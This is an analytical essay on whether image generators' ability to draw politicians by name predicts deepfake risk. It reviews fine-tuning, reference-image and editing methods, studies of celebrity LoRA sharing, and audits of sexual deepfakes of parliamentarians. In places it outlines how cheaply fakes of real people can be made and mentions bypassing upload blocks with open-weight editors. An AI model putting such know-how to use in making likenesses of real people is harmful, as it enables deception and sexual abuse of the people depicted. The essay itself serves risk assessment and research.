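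An assessor should therefore test the product to learn what a voter could make now, and the model to learn what might become possible if the rules change. Anyone can do both with open-weight models. With hosted models, outsiders can test only the product, so they can only partly separate the effects of the rules from the model's ability. To do so, they can record blocked requests separately from poor likenesses, try several wordings for each politician, and repeat the test on different dates. If the service returns the rewritten prompt, as OpenAI's did for DALL·E 3, they can also check whether it still contains the politician's name.

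When a product rewrites prompts invisibly, comparing it with other products can help expose the rule. If one generator draws a generic man for "Donald Trump" while most others of its generation draw Trump, the most likely explanation is a hidden rule. The comparison doesn't help with a village mayor whom no generator can draw. A rule about her name would also do little to protect her if the same product accepted her photograph.

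## Making fakes of people the generator cannot draw by name

A village mayor's portrait is probably on the council's website. Anyone who can give that picture to a generator doesn't need one that can draw her by name. This is the most serious objection to using a generator's ability to depict public figures as a sign of deepfake risk.

If E is the effort of making one convincing picture of a particular person by the easiest method, then

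E = min(E_name, E_fine-tuning, E_reference, E_editing)

A likeness test provides evidence only about E_name, the effort needed to get the picture by typing the person's name. If the generator can't draw the mayor by name, E_name is very high, but E can still be low because the other three methods take her face from photographs.

### Three ways to supply a face

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a few pictures of one person, so that it links a word to that face. The word can be the person's name or an invented one. The most common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights W, the adapted one uses

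W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. The addition is therefore cheap to train and easy to share.

The model must already be able to draw faces in general from different angles, at different ages and in different light. The photographs supply what is particular to this person. The fine-tuned model might do very well on a likeness test that the original failed.

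Conditioning on a reference image requires no training by the user. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Way To Steal My Face*, divide the process into two stages. An encoder that has learned from many faces first extracts the identity from the photograph as an embedding, y. The generator then takes in y along with the prompt. At each step, the influence of the photograph is the difference between two noise estimates,

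ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε_θ(xₜ, t, ∅)

where ∅ means that the network received no identity. Moving the noisy picture xₜ in the direction this difference indicates makes it look more like the person in the photograph. The encoder has to be good at telling faces apart, but it need not have seen this one before, and the name does not appear in the calculation.

Many current products accept reference images. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 and can keep five people consistent across pictures. The open-weight Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten images.

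Editing starts from a real photograph and changes part of it. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, gives a formula for pasting an edit back into the original:

out = x(1 − w) + ew

Here x is the original photograph, e is the edited version and w is a mask with values between 0 and 1. Where w is 0, the original pixels remain. If the forger only puts an envelope of cash in a minister's hand, her face can stay unchanged. The generator then has to draw the envelope in matching light, which requires no information about the minister.

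### Nearly 35,000 downloadable variants

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how widely people share models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. It covered all 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These variants had 14.9 million downloads from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. About 80% were LoRA variants.

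The researchers counted every variant with the tag as a deepfake variant, because an initial check suggested that almost all of them were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. For ethical reasons they generated no images, so the study shows how many variants people shared and downloaded, not how good the likenesses were. It also leaves out untagged and privately shared variants. Downloads were spread widely across the variants, with an average of about 430 each, and the hundred most popular accounted for only a tenth of the total.

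Of those hundred, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a group. Film and television accounted for 46, music for 25, adult entertainment for 14 and internet fame for 13. Politics was not among the occupations listed, so the study is weak evidence about how often people make political deepfakes this way. It is better evidence that a subject need not be famous. More than 1,000 variants had a tag referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there, so a generator is unlikely to have learned her face from captions.

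Guidance on Civitai recommended 20 to 30 pictures for a variant of Flux, although some of the most popular variants used about 200. According to one tutorial, training took as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. These are claims by people who make variants, and Hawkins and colleagues did not test them. Verma and colleagues needed about 250 photographs in their fine-tuning experiment, far more than the recommended 20 to 30, probably because they mixed the photographs with thousands of unrelated pictures to imitate ordinary training, which a forger has no reason to do.

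The study also provides a rough check on whether generators that produce better likenesses from a name are misused more in this way. Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and another hosting site, Hugging Face. Identifiable people were the subject of 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Yet Flux would have seemed safer than SDXL based on the likeness scores from Alper and colleagues.

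This doesn't show that people fine-tune a generator because it draws poor likenesses. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the popularity of Flux to its better pictures and cheaper customisation, and their Stable Diffusion group includes many older versions. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a later study of sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan, found that 35.9% of the LoRA variants shared there were based on SDXL and 29.5% on Flux. People evidently fine-tune both the generator that draws named people well and the one that draws them badly.

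The count of nearly 35,000 is out of date. Civitai removed variants depicting real people in May 2025, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan. Posts there about where to find such tools rose briefly in July and August, which suggests that some sharing moved elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that 63% of the variants linked from one archive had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available for download.

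### How much of a face survives

The studies of reference images and editing measure likeness directly. The supplement to *MYSTIQUE* compares the paper's face-replacement method with two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-Image 2.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. The scores below are average ArcFace similarities to other real photographs of the target.

| Method | Photographs of the target supplied | 240 people in the main benchmark | 40 celebrities |
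|---|---|---|---|
| MYSTIQUE | Up to 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Image | 8 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Gemini | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On the main benchmark, a real photograph of the target scored 0.68 and a photograph of someone else scored 0.01. The commercial models therefore reproduced much of the target's face, but far from all of it.

Human raters ranked the methods differently. They saw photographs of the target and two unlabelled results, and chose the result that looked more like the target. They chose GPT-Image over MYSTIQUE in 63% of trials, even though GPT-Image had a much lower ArcFace score. They chose MYSTIQUE over Gemini in 61%.

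Realism seems to have influenced the raters' choices. They found GPT-Image's picture more realistic than MYSTIQUE's in 85% of trials. In the remaining 32 trials, they chose MYSTIQUE's as the better likeness about 28 times. Someone scrolling past a fake of a politician will probably judge it similarly, so a modest ArcFace score is little reassurance.

It is harder to tell whether these models do better with famous faces. Both commercial models scored higher on the celebrities, GPT-Image by 0.03 and Gemini by 0.09. But the scores of the twelve specialised face-swapping methods in the same comparison, which have no obvious use for a celebrity's name, changed by between −0.04 and +0.06. Only Gemini's gain is outside that range. Gemini may have drawn on what it had already learned about the celebrities, but 40 people are too few to be sure. The comparison is also imperfect because *MYSTIQUE* does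 not say that the people in its main benchmark are unknown.

Ilyosbekov's experiment rules out prior knowledge of the people pictured, because they do not exist. He made 15 test pictures from eight computer-generated faces and used five commercial image editors to change the jaw or nose. The median ArcFace similarity between the original and edited faces was 0.80. The edits cost about five cents per picture.

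That figure is inflated because the software compared each result with the photograph it was made from. One editor, FLUX 3, returned some pictures almost unchanged. But on the nose edits it made clear changes and still had the highest median similarity of the five editors, 0.81. The earlier FLUX.1 models' trouble with celebrity names therefore does not indicate how well FLUX 3 preserves a face in a photograph.

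Placing an unfamiliar person in a new scene is harder. *AnyPhoto* (2026) tests this with rare people who do not appear in its training data. Its pictures had an average similarity of 0.59 to the reference photographs but only 0.42 to a separate real photograph of the scene it was trying to match. That is still higher than the average of 0.26 for politicians above the threshold in the study by Verma and colleagues, where the model was given only a name. The two studies may have used different face-recognition software, so the comparison is approximate.

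Repeated edits gradually weaken a likeness. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) gave six models photographs of celebrities and four successive instructions, such as changing the hair colour and then adding a hat. Most models preserved more than 70% of the original similarity score. They also made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, which a forger might have to correct. Everyone in the photographs was a celebrity, so the study can't show whether familiarity with the faces helped.

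Researchers could test how much a learned name adds by giving the same editor equally good photographs of people with high and low name-based scores.

### The altered paparazzi photographs

In November 2026, accounts on X were posting fake pictures that made celebrities look ill, pregnant or unfaithful. Dupré (2026) compared them with the originals in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*. In one fake, the forger had made the singer Billie Eilish look extremely thin and replaced her water bottle with a cigarette. Another showed the singer Miley Cyrus kissing a "mystery woman" who was wearing the clothes of Cyrus's fiancé, because the real photograph showed him instead.

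Dupré attributes the pictures' realism to how much of the original photo remained, including the street, the clothes and the awkward angle of a paparazzi shot. The motive was probably money, since verified accounts on X can earn a share of the revenue when their posts spread.

All these people are famous, so many generators could probably have drawn them by name, but the forgers edited photographs anyway. The ability to draw a celebrity from scratch seems to have been of little use for this kind of fake.

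One picture, which showed a much heavier Cyrus, was an edited photograph of the actress Lena Dunham. Dupré does not report which tools or prompts the forgers used. The forger might have supplied a second photograph, of Cyrus, or simply asked the editing tool to turn Dunham into her. The tool could follow that request only if its model had learned Cyrus's face, so the ability to depict people by name can matter in editing when the forger wants to put a new person into the picture.

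### When a name is still easier

Defenders of the likeness test can reply that the effort of finding and uploading a photograph matters, even if it is small. Typing a name takes seconds and requires no source image, which might be enough to tempt someone who would not bother with anything more complicated. Whether the saving is important depends on how many pictures the forger wants, and of whom. The cost of making n usable pictures of one person is roughly

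F + nm/p

where F is the cost of obtaining a photograph, m is the cost of one attempt and p is the share of attempts that succeed. With a name, F is zero.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and succeeds 40% of the time with a name and 80% with a photograph, and that finding the photograph takes a minute of work worth 25 cents. The 5 cents is close to what Ilyosbekov paid, and the other figures are invented. One usable picture then costs about 13 cents with the name and 31 cents with the photograph. Since the photograph only has to be found once, the costs are equal at four usable pictures, and the photograph is cheaper beyond that.

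Using names is therefore cheaper for mass production only if the fakes depict many different people. One picture each of a thousand politicians would cost $125 by name and about $313 with photographs. This assumes that the generator can draw all thousand by name. A program that collected official portraits automatically would also remove most of the difference. The politicians whom a generator can draw by name tend to be those whose photographs are easiest to find, so the saving is smallest for the people with the highest likeness scores.

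Another possible advantage of a learned face is that the model may have seen it from many angles. A single portrait doesn't show what a politician looks like in profile or when she laughs. *MYSTIQUE*'s own score rose from 0.47 with one photograph to 0.60 with 24. However, *MYSTIQUE* found no improvement in GPT-Image's likenesses beyond three photographs, so the advantage may be small for commercial products.

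Generating a picture from a name could also help a forger avoid leaving evidence. Dupré found the Dunham photograph with a reverse-image search, which looks for copies of a picture online. A picture made from a name has no original to find, but often neither does one made from a reference image, since the generator can invent a new pose and background.

The reply is strongest for a product that accepts names but blocks uploaded photographs of real people, because the name may then be the only practical way to get a likeness. An assessor should check that such a block works, because GPT-Image produced a scoreable result for about 93% of the pairs in *MYSTIQUE*, both for celebrities and in the main benchmark. Those requests went through OpenAI's developer interface, and a consumer app might be stricter. A user can avoid the block altogether by using an open-weight editor.

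Protecting photographs would also make a generator's ability to draw people by name more important. Xiong and colleagues add faint changes to a picture that disrupt both the extraction and the injection of identity. Earlier protections worked much less well against the use of reference images than against fine-tuning. But a politician can alter only the pictures she publishes, not those that press photographers have taken of her.

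### Evidence that the effort matters

Researchers could settle much of this by having volunteers make fakes of politicians, half of whom have high likeness scores and half low ones. They would randomly assign some volunteers to use only names and let the others upload photographs as well. If the volunteers who could upload photographs succeeded just as quickly with both groups of politicians, the likeness score would have little bearing on risk wherever uploads are available. If many of them gave up when the name failed, even though they could have used a photograph, the reply would be right about casual users.

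If drawing someone by name is a good substitute for fine-tuning, records of downloadable variants should show fewer variants of people whom the original model draws well than of equally famous people whom it draws badly. The most popular variants that Hawkins and colleagues list include ones of Emma Watson and Scarlett Johansson, whom the older generators could very probably draw by name. This suggests that many users wanted more than the likeness they could get from a name, but two examples don't properly compare the two groups.

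Researchers could also count how many of the political fakes that have already circulated are edits of an existing photograph. Changes to products would provide evidence about whether having to supply a photograph reduces the number of fakes. If a company began blocking politicians' names but still accepted their photographs, and fakes of those politicians became rarer while fakes of others did not, the extra effort would have made a difference. No decline would suggest that forgers had switched to photographs or had been using them all along.

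## Whether likeness predicts who is deceived and who is targeted

If a likeness score indicates deepfake risk, it should help predict whether viewers believe the fakes and which politicians appear in them. Nobody appears to have compared likeness scores with either outcome. The closest evidence comes from experiments on viewers, counts of election deepfakes and an audit of European parliamentarians, and suggests that other factors matter more.

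### Fakes of familiar faces

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell synthetic pictures of celebrities from real ones. The researchers collected one photograph of each of 100 internationally famous people, mostly Hollywood actors. They uploaded each photograph to ChatGPT and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. They adjusted the colour, contrast and sharpness of the results to match the photographs and cropped all the images to the head and neck.

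Each of the 115 participants saw 100 celebrity pictures, half of them real, and judged whether each was real. The celebrity's name appeared above each picture. Participants were right 52% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. They also rated how familiar they were with each face, from 1 to 7. The table shows how often they called a picture real, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

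| Familiarity with the celebrity | Photographs called real | Synthetic pictures called real |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | 70% | 68% |
| Lowest (1) | 59% | 66% |
| Highest (7) | 79% | 71% |

Familiarity with a face made participants more likely to accept real photographs as real, but it didn't help them spot fakes and may have made them slightly worse at it. If half the images were real and half fake, accuracy would rise only from about 47% at the lowest familiarity to about 54% at the highest. Kramer and colleagues suggest that people who know a face well tolerate small deviations because they are used to seeing it vary.

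Comparison with other photographs helped more. In another experiment, 127 new participants saw each picture between two photographs, labelled as real, of the same celebrity, and they identified 56% of the fakes, compared with 32%. Another group saw three pictures without labels and had to say which one, if any, was synthetic. They found the fake in only a third of the sets that contained one, compared with the quarter expected by chance.

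These fakes looked like photographs of the right people, yet ChatGPT would have failed a likeness test completely because it refused to draw the celebrities by name. The researchers uploaded photographs instead. ChatGPT refused some of those too, apparently because it recognised people such as Tom Hanks, so the researchers replaced them with other celebrities.

The study also contains an argument for the likeness test. Kramer and colleagues noticed informally that ChatGPT seemed to make better pictures of the more famous people, and they suggest this is because its training data included more photographs of them. If so, having learned a face in training helps the model depict it even when the user supplies a photograph. They could not test this properly because all 100 people were very famous, so they left it to future research. But they have published the synthetic pictures and the participants'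 answers, so someone could score each picture with face-recognition software and check whether the better likenesses fooled more people.

### Realism without likeness, and likeness without realism

In their first experiment, Kramer and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate images of invented people who matched ordinary photographs in age, sex, ethnicity and setting. The 110 participants recognized 20% of the synthetic faces as synthetic. Invented people were therefore at least as convincing as celebrities, though the two experiments used different photographs and participants.

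If an image generator invents a face for an obscure politician, it fails the likeness test, but the picture could still deceive people. Most people who see a picture captioned with a village mayor's name don't know what she looks like, so a picture of any plausible woman of about the right age could deceive everyone except those who know the mayor or look up her portrait.

Likeness without realism is just as easy to produce. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) shows four pictures of Barack Obama made with Midjourney. The first prompt was "Portrait of Barack Obama". The later ones added the Oval Office, a suit and tie, film grain and a brand of camera film to make the pictures look more like photographs. Most likeness tests use a bare prompt like the first one, so they provide little evidence of how realistic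 a forger's pictures could be with some effort.

Kamali and colleagues measured realism by how often people mistook generated pictures for photographs. They made more than 3,000 pictures with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, chose 450 that did not look obviously fake, and showed them alongside 149 photographs on a public website. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave about 540,000 answers. Not counting the pictures that were easiest to judge, people correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs.

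The share of correct answers ranged from 32% to 99%, depending on the synthetic picture. People did better with more time, recognising 72% of the synthetic pictures after one second and 82% after twenty. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is closer to the one-second condition.

Choosing the best result also made a big difference. The researchers used 39 of their prompts to generate another 482 pictures, without selecting among them. The original hand-picked pictures were harder to recognise as synthetic than 84% of the new ones. How realistic a generator's fakes look therefore depends partly on how patient its user is.

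Viewers did much better in this study than in the one on celebrities, probably because many of the pictures showed whole bodies, groups and objects, where more can go wrong. Close-ups of faces are harder to judge. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged difficult Midjourney pictures with 54% accuracy, and *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that many earlier studies of synthetic faces found untrained viewers close to chance. The generators that Kamali and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier, so people may do worse with newer ones on whole scenes too. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls human detection "a moving target" for this reason.

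A good likeness can also help viewers recognise a fake. Kamali and colleagues list pictures of public figures in unlikely settings, such as Donald Trump being restrained, among the signs of a synthetic image. A viewer who recognises Trump may doubt the scene because she would have heard about a real arrest, but she would not have that reason to doubt a picture of an unknown man. The study does not measure how often this happens. Synthetic pictures of Trump's arrest still went viral in March 2023, despite visible errors.

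### The scene, the caption and the channel

A picture of a politician at a lectern is not a false claim about anything. To deceive people, it needs a scene that suggests something happened, usually some words to say what, and a source that people see and trust. The number of people deceived is

N × r × p × c

where N is the number who see the picture, r is the share of them who believe it shows the politician, p is the share of those who take it for a photograph, and c is the share of those who then believe the false claim. A likeness test is informative mainly about r, and even there a caption can do some of the work.

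Suppose 100,000 people see a fake picture of a politician, 70% of those who recognise the politician take it for a photograph, and 5% of those believe the claim it is used to support. These figures are invented, although 70% is close to what Kramer and colleagues found for celebrities. If a better generator raises the share of viewers who recognise the politician from 60% to 90%, the number deceived rises by half, from 2,100 to 3,150. If a trusted news account then shares the picture, so that a million people see it and 20% of those who take it for a photograph believe the claim, the number deceived rises 40-fold, to 126,000.

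Political deepfakes in circulation usually come with words. Cyrklaff-Gorczyca and Majchrzak (2024), in *Wykorzystanie wizerunku polityków w przekazach typu deepfake*, examined 51 political deepfakes from 2023 that fact-checkers had debunked in English. Text accompanied 44 of them, either within the picture or video or in a short comment from the person who posted it. One video showed Joe Biden supposedly announcing a military mobilisation after Hamas attacked Israel. A few showed no politician's face, but something else connected with politics, such as a government building. Because fact-checkers chose which fakes to debunk, the sample probably overrepresents those with an explicit claim to check.

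The formula also leaves out who the viewers are. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that false political content mostly convinces people who already agree with its message. They expect it to have little effect on anyone else, however sophisticated the tools. A likeness score measures how well a generator depicts a politician, so it is the same for every viewer and cannot predict who will believe a fake.

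### Half of the election deepfakes were not meant to deceive

Kapoor and Narayanan also classified all 78 cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intention to deceive in 39. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, leaving 35 cases of deceptive political communication.

The 39 harmless or at least honest cases include parody, satire and open campaigning. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign, they apparently aimed to improve their material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to talk to voters, and told them it was a clone. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars made Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likeable. The cartoons had to resemble him to work, but no voter could have mistaken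 them for photographs. Satire also depends on likeness, because the audience has to recognise the politician.

Even among the deceptive cases, a generator's ability to draw a particular person's face was often irrelevant. The best-known American example was a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Trump shared synthetic pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, which implied that Taylor Swift's fans supported him, and the women did not need to look like anyone in particular.

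Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which documented falsehoods about the 2024 US election and found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common among them as AI-generated content.

These counts are limited evidence of risk. *WIRED*'s list probably misses many cases, mixes pictures with audio and chatbot errors, and predates the generators of 2025 and 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan judged what the makers intended, not whether anyone believed the content. A fake can also do damage without deceiving anyone about the facts. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had apparently stirred up "partisan animus" and cemented misleading views of candidates. But on these figures,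 an assessor who counted every recognisable picture of a candidate as a potential deception would be wrong about half the time or more.

### The audit of 5,872 parliamentarians

The best evidence about who appears in deepfakes concerns sexual deepfakes. In July 2026 the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation searched for the names of 5,872 national parliamentarians from all 27 EU countries on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or voyeuristic photographs. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reports that the search found 138 women and nine men depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it.

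Men outnumber women in these parliaments by more than two to one. Saliou (2026) reports in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* that 7.3% of the women and 0.2% of the men were victims of pornographic deepfakes. Shultz then used logistic regression, a statistical model of how several factors together affect the odds of an outcome, to adjust for age, political leaning, whether the name suggested a migration background, whether the country had a law against deepfakes, and institutional prominence (having served in a cabinet or led a party). After adjustment, the odds for women were 33 times the odds for men.

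The unadjusted ratio, calculated from the published rates, is about 35, so the adjustments hardly changed it. Differences in age or office between male and female members therefore do not explain the gap.

"Associated with" is a broad term here. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the researchers found fake sexual images or videos directly in only 38 of the 147 cases. The others involved traces of content that might have been removed, or tools offered to visitors for making such images. Some of these tools were on pages that Shultz calls "gateways", which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs next to a link to a "nudifier", an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search results that no longer led to any content.

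Shultz tested the method with 100 invented names. Only seven produced results, and those happened to belong to adult performers, so the method wasn't just picking up websites that return a page for any name. It could still have picked up websites that build pages automatically from lists of real politicians, and these might include a member whom nobody had singled out. The 38 cases with actual images are firmer evidence of targeting.

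Two other audits found a similar imbalance. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men. Eight members, all women, appeared in sexual fakes that were still online, and 22 appeared on gateways. In the United States, the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* counted more than 35,000 items depicting 26 members, including nearly one in six of the women in Congress.

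The evidence on prominence is less consistent. In the European audit, women who had been ministers or party leaders had a substantially higher predicted risk than other women. But in an earlier article also called *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz described preliminary results for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, in which seniority "predicted little". The earlier study searched only about two dozen websites and may have found too few cases to detect an effect. Websites and search engines may also cover prominent people more thoroughly, so higher office could increase the number of search results without making attacks more likely. Still, the larger audit's finding is consistent with the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026), which says that women in visible political roles face more sexualised attacks.

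### Whether likeness could have predicted the pattern

A likeness score could have predicted the gap between men and women only if generators drew female politicians much better than male ones, and there is no sign that they do. Alper and colleagues could separate real names from altered ones about equally well for both sexes with FLUX.1-dev, which suggests that the model had learned men's and women's faces to a similar extent. In the G7 experiment, Giorgia Meloni was the only woman and had the lowest score with all four generators. Those scores came from Molmo, which was unreliable at judging her face, but using them to rank the seven leaders by risk would have placed her at the lowest risk.

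A model's ability to produce a likeness from a name should matter little here because, as Rochel points out, a nudifier needs only a photograph, such as an official portrait. If it is about equally easy to make a fake of any woman in parliament, ease cannot explain why some of them appear on these websites and others don't. Shultz reported in an earlier article that many of the apps don't work on pictures of men. A model's abilities therefore do affect who is targeted, but the relevant ability is producing fake nudes of women, which a test of named faces doesn't measure.

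The audit also provides a baseline that a likeness score would have to beat. Using sex alone to predict that every woman would appear on the websites and no man would, an assessor would have identified 138 of the 147 people found there (94%) and correctly ruled out about 69% of everyone else, for an AUC of about 0.82. This prediction is still crude, because 93% of the women did not appear on the websites. A likeness score would be useful if it could identify which women were at higher risk.

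### Fame as a confounder

Women who appear in deepfakes might well have higher likeness scores than other women. An assessor could easily misread that correlation, because fame affects both. Generators tend to draw a famous politician better, but she also has more enemies, a fake of her attracts more attention, and fact-checkers and researchers are more likely to notice it. Likeness scores and recorded incidents would therefore rise together even if no forger had prompted a generator with her name.

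An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 10,000 politicians, 2,000 are famous and 8,000 are obscure. A generator draws 80% of the famous ones well and 10% of the obscure ones. Forgers target 10% of the famous ones and 1% of the obscure ones, regardless of how well the generator draws them.

| | Politicians | Targeted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, good likeness | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
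| Famous, poor likeness | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Obscure, good likeness | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Obscure, poor likeness | 7,200 | 72 | 1% |
| All with a good likeness | 2,400 | 168 | 7% |
| All with a poor likeness | 7,600 | 112 | 1.5% |

Politicians whom the image generator depicts well are nearly five times as likely to be deepfake targets as those it depicts poorly. But likeness makes no difference among famous politicians or among obscure ones, so it doesn't help predict who is targeted once fame is known.

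Fame is harder to hold constant in practice than in this example because it changes. A likeness score reflects how famous a politician was when the developer collected the training data, while the motive to attack her depends more on how famous she is now. A former minister may still have a high score after most people have lost interest in her. Researchers would therefore need to measure both past and present fame. If they measured only present fame, the likeness score could appear to add information merely because it reflects past fame.

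### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test whether likeness predicts deepfakes by measuring likeness before an election campaign and recording the deepfakes that follow. They would use several open-weight generators to make pictures of every candidate, including obscure ones, from the name alone. They would publish the likeness scores, or deposit them with someone independent, before the campaign began, so that they couldn't later choose the measure that best fit the results. Scoring early would also avoid using later generators, whose training data might include fakes from the campaign that raise the scores of the people they depict.

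During the campaign, people who did not know the scores would search equally hard for deepfakes of every candidate. Collections such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database could supply more cases, but they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. The researchers would record deceptive, sexual and satirical fakes separately, because their motives and victims differ. Where possible, they would also record whether the forger used a name, a photograph or an edited original.

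They could then fit a model such as

log(q / (1 − q)) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂F + β₃W

where q is the probability that a candidate appears in a deepfake, L is her likeness score, F is her fame, and W is 1 for women and 0 for men. A real study would add party, office, past fame and how closely contested the seat was. If β₁ is close to zero, likeness adds nothing to what the other factors already reveal. If it is clearly positive, the researchers should check whether including L improves predictions for an election that they did not use to fit the model.

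The study would have to be large, because deepfakes of any one politician are rare. A standard approximation gives the smallest value of β₁ that a study has an 80% chance of detecting as

2.8 / √(d(1 − R²))

where d is the number of candidates who appear in deepfakes, R² is the share of the variation in likeness that the other factors explain, and L is measured in standard deviations. Suppose R² is 0.28, the highest value that the *NAMESAKES* results imply for fame alone. With 147 cases, as in the European audit, the study could detect an increase of about 31% in the odds for each standard deviation of likeness. With only the 38 cases in which the audit found actual images or videos, the increase would have to be about 71%. *WIRED*'s list contains just 35 cases of deceptive political communication from a whole year of elections, so researchers would probably have to combine several elections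 and search more thoroughly.

Even a positive β₁ might reflect some aspect of fame that the researchers did not measure. A stronger test would use changes in likeness that are unrelated to fame. A new generator may depict some politicians much better than the old one did and others no better. If fakes of the first group then become more common, but fakes of equally famous politicians in the second group do not, likeness is a more plausible cause.

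Nobody appears to have run such a study, although researchers have done parts of it. Franchi and colleagues measured likeness without recording incidents, Alper and colleagues compared likeness with fame, and Shultz modelled incidents without a likeness score. An easy first step would be to generate four pictures for each of the 5,872 names in the European audit, or 23,488 in total, and add their likeness scores to Shultz's model. This would show whether likeness helps to explain which women appeared on the websites. It would be weaker than a forecast, because the audit doesn't date most of the fakes, and some may be older than the generator being tested.

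## Detecting fakes directly, compared with testing the generator

An editor who finds a suspicious picture of a politician needs to know whether that picture is fake. She can't learn this from a forecast of who might appear in deepfakes, and looking closely at the picture may not help either. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised about 71% of the images from early versions of Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. The editor will therefore probably use a detector, which is software that estimates whether an image or video is synthetic or altered.

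### Traces, mannerisms and marks

Most detectors are classifiers. A developer trains a neural network on many labeled real and synthetic examples, and the network learns which pixel patterns distinguish them. The network then scores a new image, or a sample of frames from a video, and the software flags the file as fake if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Many of these patterns are too faint to see. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, exposed them by computing

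r = x − D(x)

where x is a picture and D(x) is a copy with the noise removed. The remainder r is mostly fine texture, and its average frequency spectrum over many pictures shows the traces that generators, cameras and compression leave behind. Political fakes from social media had a very different spectrum from fakes made in laboratories. This is the main weakness of classifiers: one that learned from laboratory fakes may miss the traces of other generators, or lose them once a platform has compressed the file.

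A second kind of detector protects one known person. Its developer collects authentic footage of, say, a president and measures how her face and head move, including which movements tend to occur together. The software then measures the same things in a new clip and calculates how unusual they are for her, for example as

d = √( Σᵢ ((vᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ)² )

where vᵢ is the i-th measurement in the new clip, mᵢ is its average in the authentic footage and sᵢ is its usual variation. A large d suggests that someone else's movements, or a generator's, are driving her face. The method doesn't depend on knowing which generator the forger used.

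This kind of detector needs plenty of footage of the person, which exists for presidents but not for most village mayors. It can also raise a false alarm when the person is ill or speaking in an unusual setting, and it will miss an edit that changes only the background. A still picture has no movements to measure, so the detector can check only the person's appearance, and a fake with a good likeness will pass. None of the three political studies below tested this kind of detector, so they can't show how well it works.

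The third approach looks for a mark that the generator's developer added on purpose. A watermark is a pattern of pixel changes too small for people to see but detectable with the right software. A provenance record is a note attached to the file, listing the camera or program that made the image and any later edits. The note is digitally signed so that tampering with it can be detected. Content Credentials is an industry standard for these records.

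Checking a file for a mark gives a clear answer only when the mark is there. A file without a mark could still be fake, because a screenshot usually loses the provenance record and many open-weight generators add no mark. A file with a mark has passed through an AI tool, but that doesn't mean the scene in it is false.

### Political fakes collected from social media

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of political fakes and suspected fakes posted since 2018. Ten professional annotators labelled each item as real, fake or uncertain, and experts on political deepfakes reviewed the doubtful ones. Most items came from the United States and had low resolution.

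The researchers used every detector as its makers supplied it, as an ordinary user would. They tried twelve academic classifiers, three from a research programme run by the US military agency DARPA, nine commercial tools and ten vision-language models. The table shows some of the results. "Missed" is the share of fakes that the detector accepted as real.

| Detector | Origin | AUC, images | Missed, images | AUC, videos | Missed, videos |
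|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | Academic | 0.75 | 18.5% | 0.70 | 3.8% |
| PG-FDD | Academic | 0.65 | 8.7% | 0.74 | 4.5% |
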